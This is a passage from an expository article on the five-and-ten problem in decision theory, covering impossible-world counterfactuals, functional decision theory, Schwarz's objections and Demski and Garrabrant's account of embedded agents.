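It is hard to say what makes one impossible world closer than another. Some philosophers hold that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. Kocurek describes a counterexample by David Vander Laan that resembles the five-and-ten problem. A student's program searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The sentence "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent" seems false. But a computer fault could make the program print the word, and arithmetic would still be consistent. If possible worlds were always closer, we would have to imagine such a fault, and the sentence would be true.

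An agent that asks what would happen if its program returned "five" faces the same choice. It could imagine a possible world in which a fault makes the program return "five", but that brings back the problem of the cosmic rays and the hospital bill. Under functional decision theory, it instead imagines a world in which the program works properly and still returns "five", and such a world is impossible. The theory therefore seems to need impossible worlds that are sometimes closer than possible ones, and a way to find the right one.

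### Whether the supposition has to be impossible

Schwarz doubts that we have any good model for such suppositions. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. If functional agents reasoned like this, every choice would lead to every outcome. Their probabilities would also be incoherent, because an agent that supposes its program returns "five" should still be certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the program returns "ten".

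He also asks what else the agent should imagine changing when it imagines taking the five. Suppose the same program will later choose between a $20 bill and a $100 bill at another table. If the agent should also imagine taking the twenty there, it may reject the five partly because of the money on the other table.

His alternative is for the agent to suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes the five, which involves nothing impossible. This often works for copies as well. If a factory installed the same program in two machines, a machine of a different kind would probably have a twin of that kind, so the agent can still compare 2 with 1 and cooperate.

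Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function the agent really uses. The agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition. This objection isn't entirely convincing, because if the agent had used a different function, the predictor would have predicted that one instead. The objection is stronger for two programs on opposite sides of the universe that compute the same function by coincidence. Changing one program's design wouldn't affect the other, so only the impossible supposition would change both choices.

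### How people take the ten

People seem to have no trouble with the two bills, although they are part of the world they reason about and often know what they will choose. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters, Alexei and Emmy, to explain why this is puzzling. Alexei is playing a video game. He can work out what each button does and press the best one, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. If the two bills were in his game, he would compare two buttons and take the ten. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her choice is one more fact about it.

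They suggest that people take the ten by thinking like Alexei. Someone who considers taking the five thinks only about the consequences outside herself, and sees that she would have five dollars. She doesn't ask what kind of person would do that or what must have gone wrong. An agent does roughly the same thing when it cuts the three-node diagram.

The problem also looks easy to anyone reading about it, which Demski and Garrabrant think may be misleading. A reader can try different agents in the problem because the description has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and left a place to insert one. They say that making this separation is most of what solving the problem requires. An agent inside the world has to make it itself, and it can't observe how its payoff would vary with its choice.

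Demski and Garrabrant argue that a mystery would remain even if there were no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent, because people and other intelligent agents still do something that lets them choose well. When researchers try to write it down as a formal procedure, they keep getting agents that take the five.

People can be led to take the five. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggested offering people five dollars without saying anything else, and giving ten to anyone who refuses. Most would presumably accept the five, but they wouldn't be making the money-optimizer's mistake, because nobody told them about the ten.
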